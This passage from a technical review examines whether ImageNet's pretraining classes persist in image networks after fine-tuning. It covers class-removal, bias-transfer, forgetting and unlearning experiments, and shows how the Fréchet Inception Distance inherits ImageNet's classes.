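This is only weak evidence against inheritance, because effective robustness is a narrow measure. It doesn't change if coarse labels lower a network's scores on both sets of cameras in the usual proportion. F1 scores did tend to be higher with finer pretraining labels, as Hong and colleagues found for accuracy. The result may also depend on the task. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that on some other datasets, pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch lie on the same line after fine-tuning.

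### Removing whole classes

Some pretraining classes can make a network worse at a later task. To find them, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, pretrained 7,540 copies of a ResNet-18, each on a different random half of ImageNet-1k's classes, and adapted them to new tasks. They defined the influence of a class C on a target image t as

influence = (average score on t with C) − (average score on t without C)

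where the score is the probability that the adapted network gives to the correct label. A negative value means that the class does harm. They removed classes in large random batches because leaving out a single dog breed, with more than a hundred others still there, would probably change very little.

Next they removed the most harmful classes for each task and pretrained again. For comparison, they pretrained only on related classes, meaning those above or below a target class in WordNet. The results below are for frozen features.

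| Target task | All of ImageNet-1k | Without the most harmful classes | Related classes only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pets (37 cat and dog breeds) | 83.4% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 broad classes) | 81.2% | 83.6% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 59.4% | 61.5% | 55.2% |
| Stanford Cars (196 car models) | 39.6% | 40.6% | 21.7% |
| Birdsnap (500 bird species) | 38.4% | 39.2% | 26.7% |

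The gain exceeded one percentage point on five of the eleven tasks Jain and colleagues tried, and there was no gain on a dataset of flowers. These figures are slightly optimistic because they are the best results over different numbers of removed classes. Still, the improvements on pets and CIFAR-10 are much larger than the variation between runs, and they came from using less pretraining data.

The last column is harder to interpret. For pets, the related classes alone were almost as good as the best selection, presumably because ImageNet-1k has so many of the same breeds. For birds, they were far worse than the full dataset. Pretraining on many classes other than birds, or at least on the extra pictures, apparently helps a network recognise bird species.

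The ImageNet classes that helped most on CIFAR-10 included "tailed frog" and "sorrel" (horses), which match CIFAR-10's own frog and horse classes. "Bookshop" and "jigsaw puzzle" were among the most harmful. CIFAR-10 labels ostriches only as "bird", but the pictures that benefited most from ImageNet's ostrich class were of ostriches. Other connections were only visual. The "starfish" class had the most effect on pictures with a similar shape, and "rapeseed" on pictures with yellow-green colours. Pretraining on a class may therefore carry over a shape or colour that was useful for recognising it, rather than the whole category.

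In one example, an old category seems to have interfered with a new task. The adapted network often classified one CIFAR-10 picture of a dog as a horse, and the sorrel horse class from pretraining had a strong negative influence on that picture. When Jain and colleagues pretrained without sorrels, the network classified the picture correctly more often. Removing such a class does not reliably help, though. Among 26 pairs of a picture and a class with very strong negative influence, removal made correct answers more frequent in 16 and less frequent in 9.

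Removing the sorrel class also removes its photographs of horses, and those photographs may have caused the mistake regardless of their label. To isolate the label's effect, an experiment would have to keep the photographs and merge the sorrel class with another class.

### Tasks that the old classes barely cover

The car results fit an earlier observation by Kornblith and colleagues, who tested 16 networks on 12 datasets. Full fine-tuning from ImageNet beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations, but the advantage was small on Stanford Cars and on a dataset of aircraft models. Their best network for Stanford Cars, Inception v4, reached 93.3% accuracy with pretraining and 92.7% without. On the aircraft dataset, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%.

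ImageNet-1k has 12,455 training pictures of cars, more than the 8,144 in Stanford Cars, so a lack of car pictures doesn't explain why pretraining helped less on cars. But ImageNet-1k sorts its car pictures into only 10 classes, such as "sports car", while Stanford Cars has 196 classes by make, model and year. Pretraining helped more on birds, food and pets, and ImageNet-1k has 59 classes of birds, about 45 of food and most of the cat and dog breeds in the pets dataset.

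This comparison supports the idea that a taxonomy's coverage limits what a network learns from the pictures, but Kornblith and colleagues did not change the classes, and the datasets differ in other ways. A dataset of 102 kinds of flowers is a partial exception, since pretraining helped even though ImageNet-1k covers flowers poorly. This may be because the dataset has only 2,040 training images. A direct test would be to relabel ImageNet's 12,455 car pictures by make and model and pretrain again.

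Pretraining still helped with cars and aircraft. With it, Inception v4 reached a given accuracy in about a tenth of the training steps it needed without pretraining. On aircraft, pretraining also improved accuracy when there were fewer than about 16 training images per class. ImageNet's broad vehicle classes evidently gave the model a good starting point, but enough new data could substitute for it.

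The concept-distance benchmark of Sariyildiz and colleagues examines coverage more systematically by holding the pretraining classes fixed and varying the new ones. It measures the similarity of two synsets by how specific their closest shared ancestor is. If p(c) is the share of all concepts in the hierarchy that fall under c, then the information content of c is IC(c) = −log p(c), and

similarity(a, b) = 2 × IC(closest shared ancestor) / (IC(a) + IC(b))

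Suppose a hierarchy has 1,000 concepts, and a and b have nothing below them, so each has a share of 1/1,000. If their closest shared ancestor covers 10 concepts, their similarity is 2/3, but if it covers 500, their similarity is 0.1. Sariyildiz and colleagues scored each of 5,146 new classes by its highest similarity to any of the 1,000 old ones and used these scores to form their five groups. Other distance measures, including one based on word use in text instead of WordNet, led to similar observations.

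Accuracy fell with distance from the original classes even for networks pretrained without labels, so differences between training methods are more informative than the fall itself. Several methods that change the labels during pretraining, for example by blending two images and their labels, raised accuracy on the original 1,000 classes but not on unfamiliar ones. Two vision transformers about the same size as a ResNet-50 were also clearly more accurate than it on the original classes, but slightly less accurate on the most distant group.

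Kornblith and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied four training settings, including label smoothing, which trains the model to be slightly less than certain of the correct class. Together, the settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point. With frozen features, however, they affected accuracy on new tasks as much as choosing the worst of the 16 networks instead of the best. Full fine-tuning, which lets all the weights change, removed most of the damage, as it did with Hong and colleagues' coarse labels.

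### A thousand different classes

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether replacing all of ImageNet's classes would considerably change the results of image research. They built a dataset of the same size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, using WordNet nouns that were not in ImageNet and had little to do with one another. The images came from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned pictures from the web. For each noun, they chose images whose captions were close in meaning to its WordNet definition. Nobody checked the images, so the labels are much noisier than ImageNet's. The best network reached about 50% accuracy, compared with about 85% on ImageNet.

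Salaudeen and Hardt then trained six network designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), from scratch on the new dataset. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each later design improved on AlexNet by a similar proportion on both datasets. To avoid steering the results toward the known order, they fixed in advance which settings they could tune and how many runs each design could have.

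This is good evidence that progress in network design did not depend on ImageNet's particular classes. It is much weaker evidence about inheritance, because six designs could rank in the same order on two datasets and still learn very different features from each.

To test transfer, Salaudeen and Hardt pretrained each model design separately on ImageNet and ImageNot, then adapted it to CIFAR-10, both with frozen features and with full fine-tuning. Designs that did better on ImageNot generally did better on CIFAR-10, so ImageNot's arbitrary classes also produced reusable features. However, they describe these features as noisier than ImageNet's and attribute this to ImageNot's noisy labels.

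CIFAR-10 is also an easy test of the classes, since a network only has to distinguish things like airplanes, frogs and trucks. Many different taxonomies could produce good enough features for that, particularly two that both consist of WordNet nouns. The pets dataset would have been more revealing, because ImageNot has nothing like ImageNet's long list of dog breeds.

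## Tests of image models after fine-tuning

Researchers look for old categories in a fine-tuned network by checking which images it treats as similar, pasting objects from the old classes into new pictures, or testing whether its features still separate classes that the new task does not use.

### New images that land beside old classes

Pretraining classes should be easiest to find when a developer freezes all of the network except the last layer, since the frozen layers stay as they were after pretraining. Freezing is still common. CLIP is widely used as a frozen feature extractor, according to *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026), and a standard measure of generated images uses frozen ImageNet features.

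In *CrossTransformers*, Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020) use the term supervision collapse for a network's loss of any information that its training task did not require. This resembles class collapse, but they looked for it in images of classes the network had never seen. They trained a network on 712 ImageNet classes and held out 130 others. The held-out classes were all devices, a WordNet category that includes bassoons and screws, and the training classes included no devices. They then took 1,000 images from the held-out classes and found the nine nearest neighbours of each, the images with the most similar features, in a collection of 130 images from each of the 842 classes.

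For 55.3% of the 1,000 images, two or more of the nine neighbours came from the same training class. Only 34.1% had any neighbour from their own class. Picking neighbours at random would give about 4% and 1%, so the features carried some information about the new classes. One picture of a knot had several gila monsters among its neighbours, and a picture of a screw had both single buckeyes and a pile of them. The buckeye pictures look quite different from one another, which suggests that the network had detected some sign of the class "buckeye" in the screw and ignored the rest of the picture.

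Some of these matches are reasonable, because a good network might place a screw near a hammer. A better test of the labels' role is to reduce their influence and see whether the matches improve. Doersch and colleagues retrained the network with half of its training exercises changed, so that it had to tell individual images apart instead of classes. The share of images with two or more neighbours from one training class fell to 43.3%, and the share with a neighbour from the right class rose to 48.8%. The photographs were the same, so the class labels probably caused part of the collapse. However, the changed exercises also distorted the images more heavily, which may have contributed to the improvement.

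In *LAVA*, Nassar, Hayat and colleagues (2022) found similar errors in a vision transformer trained on the same 712 classes. It placed a picture of a bench among oxcarts and an orange among robins. They also measured collapse with 1,000 clipart images, as the share of each image's ten nearest neighbours that were ImageNet photographs. The share was 25% for the network trained on labels and 21.7% for one pretrained without them. The small difference suggests that labels explain little of this figure. The measure is also broad, since it counts a clipart hamburger matched with photographs of cheeseburgers as collapse, just like a clipart Mona Lisa matched with book jackets.

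### Tennis balls and fences in a model with no class for them

A network that has learned the class "tennis ball" may respond to round yellow shapes in general. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain et al., 2022) tested whether this kind of response survives when a developer adapts the network to a task without tennis balls.

In one experiment, researchers pasted shapes onto ImageNet pictures and tested a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. A yellow circle made the network predict "tennis ball" more often, and a chain-like pattern made it predict "chainlink fence" more often. The researchers then adapted the network to CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include neither, and pasted the same shapes onto the CIFAR-10 test pictures. That test set has equal numbers of each class, so a model that ignores the shapes should spread its answers almost evenly. A model trained from scratch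 on CIFAR-10 did so. The adapted models' answers were heavily skewed, both with frozen features and after full fine-tuning, and the chain pattern pushed them toward one class.

The effect also appeared with another shape and on other datasets. A pasted hat, which pushes ImageNet models toward predicting "cowboy hat", also skewed the adapted CIFAR-10 model. The chain pattern skewed models adapted to birds, flowers, food and scenes, and the yellow circle skewed models adapted to aircraft, birds, scenes and CIFAR-100.

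None of the models adapted to CIFAR-10 can output "tennis ball", because the new last layer has no such class. The old category survives only as a sensitivity to yellow circles, which now makes some unrelated class more likely. This fits the orthogonal-direction argument that fine-tuning cannot change a model's response to something absent from the new data. CIFAR-10 probably has few chainlink fences, so training on it would do little to weaken the model's response to them.

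This inheritance may come from ImageNet's labels or only from its photographs. ImageNet has a separate class for chainlink fences, so pretraining directly rewarded the network for detecting them. But the network might have learned to detect such a regular pattern from the photographs even without the label. Comparing it with a model trained from scratch doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because that model had neither ImageNet's photographs nor its labels. As with the sorrel horses, isolating the label's effect would require merging the class with another, which Salman and colleagues did not try.

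### Cues that come from the choice of photographs

Their other experiments are about sample bias. In the first, they pasted a small yellow square onto a fraction of the pictures in ImageNet's 118 dog classes, for example 10%, and left the labels unchanged. The square thus became a sign of a dog. They adapted the network to tasks whose training pictures contained no squares and measured

attack success rate = P(wrong answer with the square, given a right answer without it)

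If a model classifies 900 test pictures correctly and the square makes it misclassify 180 of them, the rate is 20%. A square can cause errors by itself by hiding part of an object, so the experiment included a network pretrained on unaltered pictures for comparison.

The network pretrained with squares was more sensitive to them on every target dataset tested. The effect was weaker after full fine-tuning than with frozen features, and it did not depend on how many of the dog pictures used in pretraining contained a square. In a repeat of the test on CIFAR-10, all the other network designs were less sensitive to the square after full fine-tuning than the ResNet-18 was, so the main results may overstate how well such cues survive.

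The attack success rate counts any wrong answer, so it does not show whether the square still pushes predictions toward dogs or similar animals. It is therefore not evidence that the category "dog" has survived.

Salman and colleagues also tested cues that occur naturally. They trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs on photographs in which people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. Then they fine-tuned it on 485 new pictures of each animal, all without people. The presence of a person still affected its predictions. The old and new tasks had the same two classes, so the network's reliance on this cue must have come from the choice of photographs.

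The last experiment used a network trained to label faces "young" or "old". Its pretraining data had 4,000 young women and 4,000 old men, but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. A comparison network was trained on 2,500 faces from each of these four groups. Both networks were then adapted to 10,000 other faces, half young and half old, and the share of men was varied.

| Cue learned in pretraining | New training data | With frozen features | After full fine-tuning |
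| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow square means dog | No squares | Persists | Persists, but weaker |
| Yellow square means dog | Squares spread evenly over all classes | Partly persists | Removed |
| Person means dog | No people | Persists | Persists |
| Man means old, woman means young | Women only | Persists | Persists |
| Man means old, woman means young | Equal numbers of men and women in each age group | Persists | Persists |

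The second row shows a limit of training only a new last layer. Adding squares to every class teaches that layer that the square is uninformative, but if the frozen features mix the square with signs of real objects, the layer cannot ignore the square without losing some information about the objects. Full fine-tuning can separate them. The last row is more troubling for developers because balancing the data was not enough even when every weight could change.

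### Classes that a model only seems to forget

A developer may also fine-tune a model on only some of its old classes and later need the others. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens to the classes that are absent from the new data.

In one test, researchers took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k photographs and fine-tuned all its weights on pictures in other styles. They used ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-S, which contains sketches of all 1,000. For each dataset, they fine-tuned the model on a random half of the classes and tested it on all of them. Averaged over the two datasets, accuracy on the classes left out of fine-tuning fell from 23.8% to 3.5%, while accuracy on the classes included in it rose from 23.5% to 81.3%.

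This looks like severe forgetting. To find out whether the features had really lost the absent classes, Mai and colleagues used the nearest-class-mean test, which bypasses the last layer. They set aside some labeled pictures of every class in the new style, passed them through the network and averaged the features for each class c to get a mean μ_c. Then they scaled the features of each test picture to length one and assigned the picture to the class with the closest mean:

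predicted class = the c with the smallest ‖ f(x)/‖f(x)‖ − μ_c ‖

On this test, accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% before fine-tuning to 50.5% after. On Office-Home, a smaller dataset of everyday objects in four visual styles, it rose from 73.7% to 75.8%, even though ordinary accuracy on those classes fell from 65.5% to 22.4%.

The fault therefore had to lie in the scores. Mai and colleagues split the probability that the model gives to an absent class into two factors:

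P(class c) = P(any absent class) × P(class c, given that it is an absent class)

Only the first factor had worsened. When the model could choose only among the absent classes, it did so at least as well as before fine-tuning.

Suppose a model fine-tuned without the class "teapot" is shown a sketch of a teapot. It gives "teapot" a score of 6, another class absent from fine-tuning 4, and one of the fine-tuned classes 9. The model's answer is wrong, but it still ranks "teapot" above the other absent class. Adding a constant γ = 4 to the scores of all absent classes raises "teapot" to 10 and corrects the answer. The same constant applies to every picture, so the model doesn't have to be retrained.

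It is hard to choose γ without any pictures of the absent classes. Mai and colleagues tried two methods. One uses the fine-tuning pictures to measure how far the absent classes score below the incorrect fine-tuning classes. The other splits the fine-tuning classes into two groups, treats one as absent, and looks for the γ that balances accuracy between the groups. They also chose γ using the test pictures, to estimate the best possible result.

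| Model | Accuracy on fine-tuned classes | Accuracy on absent classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5% | 23.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 81.3% | 3.5% |
| With γ from the gap in scores | 80.3% | 30.5% |
| With γ from the split classes | 60.1% | 54.0% |
| With γ chosen on the test pictures | 73.6% | 47.6% |
| Fine-tuned on all the classes instead | 72.4% | 69.8% |

Both practical methods raised accuracy on the absent classes above its level before fine-tuning, but the second lost about 21 percentage points of accuracy on the other half of the classes. No method came close to the accuracy of a model trained on all the classes in the new style.

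Why do the absent classes stay in order? No fine-tuning picture belongs to any of them, so training pushes all their scores down. Mai and colleagues found that it changes their weights in the last layer in nearly the same direction, which leaves the differences between them mostly intact. For the improvement in the features they offer a partial explanation from a small linear network. If z denotes the features of an absent-class picture x, one training step on N pictures changes them by

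change in z = −(η/N) Σᵢ gᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where η is the step size and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of fine-tuning picture xᵢ. The product xᵢ · x is large for similar pictures. A teapot sketch therefore moves mainly with the sketches that resemble it, and if the change from photographs to sketches affects similar things similarly, this movement helps.

Mai and colleagues also fine-tuned on groups of similar classes from ImageNet-S, using only the 118 dog classes, then 218 mammals and 398 animals. The features of the absent classes, which include televisions and trucks, improved less than with a random selection of classes, but they did not collapse. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent gave good results over a wide range of settings, while Adam and similar methods caused noticeable damage unless the learning rate was small enough.

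All these models kept their old last layer, including the weights for the absent classes. When a developer replaces that layer, there are no old scores to correct. The nearest-class-mean test would still work, but its result might change, because the last layer affects how the features develop. When Mai and colleagues kept the old layer frozen, nearest-class-mean accuracy on Office-Home's absent classes fell from 73.7% before fine-tuning to 69.5%. They suspect that the network had to distort its features to lower the absent classes' scores. A new last layer with no absent classes would remove the need for this distortion, so the features might survive at least as well, but this is a guess.

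### Separable features without the old labels

Images that look alike may cluster without any label, so a network could separate the absent classes well without having kept them as categories. The rise from 32.5% to 50.5% also suggests that the test measures more than memory of the old labels, because fine-tuning added no information about which pictures were teapots.

Work on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget chosen data, runs into the same problem. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), accuracy on a class to be forgotten dropped to nearly zero within the first few training steps. But a new linear classifier trained on the model's features still recognised the class almost as well as before, and the features of the class's images still clustered around their mean. The paper attributes this largely to the features being useful for recognising many things. If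 that is right, the network can represent much of what looks like a surviving category without having a category for it.

*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) removes 100 randomly chosen classes from networks trained on ImageNet-1k, then compares the resulting features with those of the original network and of a network retrained without the classes. The retrained network is the natural comparison because it has not learned the removed classes. Features closer to the original network's than to the retrained network's would be better evidence of inheritance than separability alone. The paper argues that tests based only on output scores miss this difference.

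Some methods try to remove a class from the features themselves. *POUR* (2025) builds on neural collapse, in which each class has its own direction in feature space, and removes a class by projecting the features to remove that direction. Ordinary fine-tuning isn't designed to remove classes, and it makes an old class harder to recognise only if doing so lowers the loss on the new task, or by accident.

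### How new data overwrite an old cue

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic about removing what a model inherits from pretraining. They fine-tuned every layer in all their experiments, and their results suggest that modest changes to the fine-tuning data are often enough to do this.

One of their comparisons changed little besides the pretraining labels. They pretrained one network to sort faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, into men and women. They pretrained three control networks on the same collection with other labels (whether the person wore a hat, had bangs or was chubby). They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 images to recognise one of 11 other attributes and measured how much more often it wrongly reported the attribute for one gender than for the other. Compared with the most biased control,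 pretraining on gender increased this gap for four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes) and made no difference for the other seven.

This is better evidence of inherited labels than the tennis-ball test, because the pretraining photographs came from the same source. But two gender labels make a very small taxonomy, and the trace disappeared with more fine-tuning data. The network pretrained on gender matched a control after about 512 fine-tuning images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Wang and Russakovsky found that an old cue lasts longer when it is useful for the new task and when the new attribute is hard to see.

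They then tried to correct the bias without choosing a different pretrained model. In their task for bags under the eyes, 20% of the people with this attribute were women. They raised that share to 30% in the 1,024 fine-tuning images but left the test images unchanged. For a network pretrained with MoCo, a method that uses no labels, the gap in false positives fell from 0.46 to 0.27. Its AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, stayed at 0.88. At 40% women, the gap was 0.05 and the AUC was 0.85. Giving more weight to some of the existing images also helped, though less. These figures overstate how much inherited bias the change removed, because the original fine-tuning images had their own imbalance.

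Another experiment by Wang and Russakovsky more closely resembles the problem of a subclass missing from an old taxonomy. They combined pairs of attributes into broader classes, such as blond and brown hair into "light hair". They pretrained one network to recognise only the first attribute in each pair and another to recognise only the second, then fine-tuned both on 128 images with equal numbers of each attribute. On the second attribute, the network that had not been pretrained to recognise it had an AUC 0.124 lower than the other network.

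Raising the second member's share of the positive examples from 10% to 30% closed the gap for 6 of the 12 pairs, and with 1,024 images, it closed the gap for 8. For the remaining pairs, it did not make up for the missing category.

Better new data can also matter more than a better pretraining dataset. Wang and Russakovsky compared a network pretrained on ImageNet with one pretrained on GeoDE, a dataset with photographs from more parts of the world. The test was to recognise household objects in Dollar Street, another geographically varied collection. With 128 fine-tuning images, 10% of them from Dollar Street, the ImageNet network scored 8.4% and the GeoDE network 13.1%. Raising the share to 20%, or about 13 more images, lifted the ImageNet network to 21.7%. (They counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five.)

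### When the results agree

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that they reached a different conclusion from Salman and colleagues because Salman's team froze layers. This explains the yellow square results well, since spreading squares evenly over the new classes failed with frozen features and worked with full fine-tuning.

In most of the tests where Salman and colleagues trained the whole network and it still relied on the cue, the new data lacked that cue. A model fine-tuned on cats and dogs without people, for example, gets no examples from which to learn that people are irrelevant. Wang and Russakovsky corrected bias by adding such examples, so their success does not conflict with this failure. The same account fits the absent classes in the work of Mai and colleagues, since fine-tuning on data that did not involve certain distinctions would do little to erase them.

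The faces are the real exception. Salman and colleagues found that the link between gender and age survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 faces with equal numbers of men and women in each age group, although Wang and Russakovsky's results suggest that this many balanced images should remove it. Age may be an unusually hard case. Wang and Russakovsky left the attribute "young" out of their own tests because it looks different in men and women, which makes gender and age difficult to separate. They also searched for a good learning rate and weight decay, whereas Salman and colleagues used one fixed setting for the faces. A cue can also become much weaker and still differ measurably from a control.

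Developers therefore can't rely on full fine-tuning to remove every cue a model learned in pretraining. It can remove a cue that appears in enough varied examples in the new data, but someone has to know about the cue to collect those examples. A developer assembling a dataset of airplanes and frogs, for instance, would be unlikely to add chainlink fences.

### CLIP and vision transformers

Most of these experiments used ResNets trained on labels. Many newer systems use CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, and developers often adapt it without changing its original weights. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) examined one such method, which trains a few extra inputs to the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's features down into a few simpler ones drawn from a list, in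 this case of 49,152. Many of these simpler features responded to something recognisable, such as a dog's nose or the colour yellow.

Adaptation changed these responses only slightly. Most of the gain in accuracy came from new links between existing concepts and the new classes. This roughly fits the tennis-ball test, which also suggests that old detectors can serve new categories. But Lim and colleagues trained the autoencoder on ImageNet images, so the list may partly reflect ImageNet's contents. CLIP's concepts also need not come from any label taxonomy.

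Differences between pretrained models may not show up in the finished system, even when the pretrained weights stay frozen. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) connected each of ten CLIP models, which had similar accuracy but different levels of social bias, to the same language model. They froze both parts and trained only a small network between them, first on more than half a million captioned images and then on a large set of questions and instructions. Across 28 comparisons, bias in the original CLIP model did not significantly predict bias in the finished system. The strongest correlation was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06.

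With only ten models, even a fairly strong relation could have a p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05, so this is weak evidence that bias doesn't transfer. Ramos and colleagues do offer a plausible reason it might not. The small network has to translate every CLIP model's features into a form that the same language model can use, and the translated features became more alike, with their average similarity rising from 0.940 to 0.994. They studied social bias, so their results are of little use for judging whether classes persist.

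*Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) finds that vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet retain some tendency to rely on where things are in an image after fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuned models relied on position slightly less than models trained from scratch on the same new data, so pretraining can weaken a bias that models would otherwise learn from the new dataset.

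## A measurement study: ImageNet classes inside the Fréchet Inception Distance

Researchers also use pretrained classifiers as measuring instruments, without further training. The best-known case is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017 to score image generators. Even when the generator makes portraits or medical scans, FID relies on the features of Inception-v3, which was trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

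### How FID works

To compute FID, researchers run a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception-v3, usually 50,000 of each. They keep the network's 2,048 features and skip the last layer. Then they fit a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to each set. It consists of a list μ, with the average of each feature, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. With r for real and g for generated,

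FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power ½ is a matrix square root. A lower score means the two sets have more similar features.

For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)². Suppose the feature responds to seat belts. It averages 5 with a standard deviation of 3 in real portraits, and 3 with a standard deviation of 2 in generated ones, so FID is 2² + 1² = 5. If someone then generates extra portraits and keeps a selection that matches the real average and standard deviation, FID drops to 0, although no picture has improved.

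### From features to classes

In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) investigate why FID sometimes disagrees with human judgement. They point out that only one linear step separates the features from the class scores. If the features f(x) of a set of images have mean μ and covariance Σ, the scores for class k, wₖ · f(x) + bₖ, have mean wₖ · μ + bₖ and variance wₖᵀΣwₖ. Two sets with the same μ and Σ therefore have the same mean and variance for every class score. For example, generated portraits can reach an FID of zero only if their "seat belt" scores have the same mean and variance as those of the real portraits.

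The reverse isn't strictly true, because some directions in the 2,048-dimensional feature space affect no class score. In practice this made little difference. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed FID from the class scores instead of the features for many snapshots of a generator in training, and the two versions were almost perfectly correlated.

They also made heatmaps of the image regions that affect FID most. Because FID applies only to large sets, they computed the statistics for 49,999 generated images and added one more. They then used the gradient of FID to weight each of Inception's 2,048 feature maps (8 × 8 grids that show where in the image a feature responds) and combined the maps into one picture.

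The portraits came from StyleGAN2, a generator trained on a collection of face photographs called FFHQ. The most important regions in their heatmaps were typically outside the face, on whatever object Inception ranked as its top class, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard. ImageNet-1k has no general class for people or faces, so some other class has to come first. The heatmaps for generated cats were much better centred on the animal, since ImageNet has several classes of cat, although a "washbasin" in the background could also matter. But the portraits and cat pictures differ in more than whether ImageNet has classes for their subjects, so the heatmaps alone can't separate the effect of the classes from the effect of the pictures themselves.

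### Better scores from the same pictures

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then tried to lower FID without improving any image. First they generated extra portraits and kept a subset in which each ImageNet class was Inception's top prediction for as many portraits as in the real set. This cut FID by 11.3% on the portraits and by 8.4% to 10.7% on four other datasets.

Next they generated 250,000 portraits and weighted them to make FID as low as possible. They used the weights as probabilities to draw 50,000 portraits, with repeats allowed. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, which would be a major improvement if it came from a better generator. But the portraits with the highest weights had visible flaws about as often as those with the lowest.

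To check whether the selected images were really better, the researchers computed the same distance with features from other networks. Absolute values are not comparable between rows.

| Source of the features | What the network learned from | Random portraits | Top class matched | Reweighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet photographs and labels | 5.30 | 4.70 (−11.3%) | 1.78 (−66.4%) |
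| ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs and labels | 6.11 | 5.59 (−8.5%) | 3.85 (−37.0%) |
| SwAV | ImageNet photographs without labels | 1.42 | 1.41 (−0.7%) | 1.24 (−12.7%) |
| CLIP | Captioned web images | 2.76 | 2.74 (−0.7%) | 2.64 (−4.3%) |

The fall to 1.78 is expected, because the weights were chosen to produce it, and one could probably game any metric this way. The ResNet-50 row is more informative. That network differs in design from Inception but learned the same classes, and its distance fell by more than a third. SwAV learned from ImageNet's photographs without the labels, and its distance fell much less. This suggests that the labels account for much of the effect, although SwAV's training method also differs in other ways.

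A further test links the effect more closely to the classes. For each image, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues kept only the list of Inception's N most probable classes, without their probabilities. They then weighted the generated portraits to match their lists to those of the real portraits. FID fell steeply even for small N, while the distance on CLIP features hardly changed. Matching classes from the middle of the ranking lowered FID much less.

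The experiments are strong evidence that a label taxonomy affects a tool in everyday use, because they used the same copy of Inception-v3 that researchers use to compute published scores. They do not show whether a taxonomy survives fine-tuning, since FID leaves all of Inception's remaining weights unchanged and nothing in the procedure could have weakened the old classes. The closest parallel is fixed-feature transfer. The bias-transfer experiments are a better guide to what happens when the weights change.

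### A generator trained with help from ImageNet

FID can mislead even when nobody deliberately manipulates it. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator learns to produce images that a second network, the critic, classifies as real, while the critic learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Projected FastGAN's critic uses features from an ImageNet classifier, so the generator may learn to reproduce details that matter for ImageNet's classes. Reproducing those details also lowers FID.

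Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared Projected FastGAN with StyleGAN2 on portraits, at a point where the two had similar FIDs and variety. Projected FastGAN's faces were clearly more distorted. In an earlier study by its developers, people also tended to rate its portraits below StyleGAN2's. The Fréchet distance computed from CLIP features was about 40% lower for StyleGAN2, so the small changes in the table's CLIP row don't mean that CLIP features are insensitive to quality.

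*Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) found something similar when it trained single-step generators to match real images in various feature spaces. The version trained on features derived from Inception had a good FID, but it did not do as well when evaluated with CLIP or with DINOv2, a network trained without labels.

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, trained generators directly on the Fréchet distance. Training on Inception features lowered one generator's FID from 3.31 to 0.81, below the 1.68 that ImageNet's validation photographs score against its training photographs. Versions trained on features from newer networks had worse FIDs but produced objects with better structure. In a separate comparison, people preferred real photographs to the best generator's images.

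Their results may also reflect shared labels. Training on the features of ConvNeXt, another classifier, lowered FID to 1.64, while training on DINOv2 features raised it to 4.89. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of labels from that of architecture, because Inception and ConvNeXt are both convolutional networks and DINOv2 is a vision transformer. Yang and colleagues describe the split in terms of architecture.

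### What FID is still good for

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues do not recommend abandoning FID. A very high value is a fairly reliable sign that training has failed, and the score is dependable for tracking a single training run. Citing conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generators, they write that when adjusting a model's settings lowers its FID, its pictures also tend to improve. FID is less reliable for comparing different designs or training methods, because one may happen to reproduce the ImageNet-related details better.

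This defence is plausible, since irrelevant details are likely to change little within one run. But there are exceptions even for a single model. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes an image by removing noise in steps. With more steps, its images scored better on ImageReward, an automatic quality score, but their FID against COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, got worse.

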